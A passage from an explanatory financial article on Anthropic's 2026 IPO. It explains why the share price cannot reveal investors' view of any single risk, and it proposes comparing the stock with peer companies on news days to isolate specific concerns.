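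Investors may have worried about the other subjects without telling a reporter. The accounts also include little about individual buyers' reasons and no names of investors who declined to buy. ARK Invest bought $90.8 million of shares on the first day. Its founder, Cathie Wood, said "We're climbing a wall of worry", a Wall Street expression for prices that rise while investors are still anxious, but the quote doesn't show which worry she had in mind.

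### Why the price doesn't settle any one concern

The sale shows that enough investors thought Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion after they could read about its losses, its computing contracts and 93 pages of risks. But one price reflects all the risks together, so it can't be used to work out what investors thought of any single one. For example, if investors saw a 5% chance that the government would take Anthropic's main models off the market and halve the company's value, that would lower a price of $83 by about $2. The shares fell by about $11 on their second day, so a $2 effect would be impossible to pick out even if every investor had estimated the risk perfectly.

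The state of the market also affected the price. Major American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic started trading, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's shares might have closed higher in a calmer week, even with the same Chinese competitors and lawsuits against the Pentagon.

Anthropic's fame helped raise its share price. Individual investors put about $772 million into the shares on the first day, the most for any debut in Vanda Research's records, according to The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026). That was less than 1% of the money raised in the IPO, so their buying alone can't explain the price. Large investors also had few other ways to buy shares in a leading AI developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far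 exceeded supply, though he isn't neutral, because OpenAI plans to sell its own shares in 2027.

The supply of Anthropic's shares was also small. The IPO covered 1.127 billion shares, about 8% of those issued. Most other shareholders had agreed not to sell for a while, although staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. When so few shares are available, the most enthusiastic investors can set the price. Skeptics have less influence because they generally have to borrow a share to bet against it, which can be difficult and expensive soon after an IPO. Moadel reports that another 165 million shares will soon become free to sell. That is about 15% of the number sold in the IPO, enough to push the price down even without bad news about the business.

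The Altoona Mirror's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) took the high price as a sign of broad enthusiasm for AI shares. But two days later, BNN Bloomberg wrote that the debut had failed to revive that enthusiasm.

Nobody had bought shares at August's $2 trillion valuation, and the first trade put the company back above it. The $500 billion gap between that valuation and the IPO valuation is therefore also a poor measure of how the prospectus's disclosures affected the company's value.

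### A fairer test

Comparing Anthropic with similar companies over the same days is a better measure of investors' opinion because it removes much of the effect of the general market. A first comparison, using Moadel's figures, covers the period from the close on November 19 to the close on December 7. Anthropic's shares rose 19%, while CoreWeave's rose 0.7%, Nvidia's fell 10% and Oracle's fell 14%. Anthropic did about 27 percentage points better than the average of the other three.

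The three companies are not close matches for Anthropic because they sell or rent out computing, which Anthropic buys. A fall in the price of computing could hurt them and help Anthropic. Nvidia also had its own troubles. The comparison also depends on the dates chosen, since Anthropic's gain would be only 4% if measured from its first trade. OpenAI would be the best match, but it has no public share price yet.

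To learn about one concern, investors would need to look at days with news about that concern and little else. If Anthropic's shares fell and Nvidia's held steady after a Chinese developer released a strong, cheap model, that would suggest that investors were worried about Claude's prices, because customers would need chips for either model. If both fell, investors might be losing confidence in AI generally. Google and Microsoft would be useful comparisons when the D.C. Circuit decides whether to rehear the Pentagon case, because they also sell AI to the government but don't carry the supply-chain label. Google would also be a useful comparison after a new ban on data center construction, because it owns many of its data centers.

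One such day would be weak evidence, because the shares can move 10% without much news about the company. Several similar events would be more convincing, preferably after more of the shares have become free to trade.
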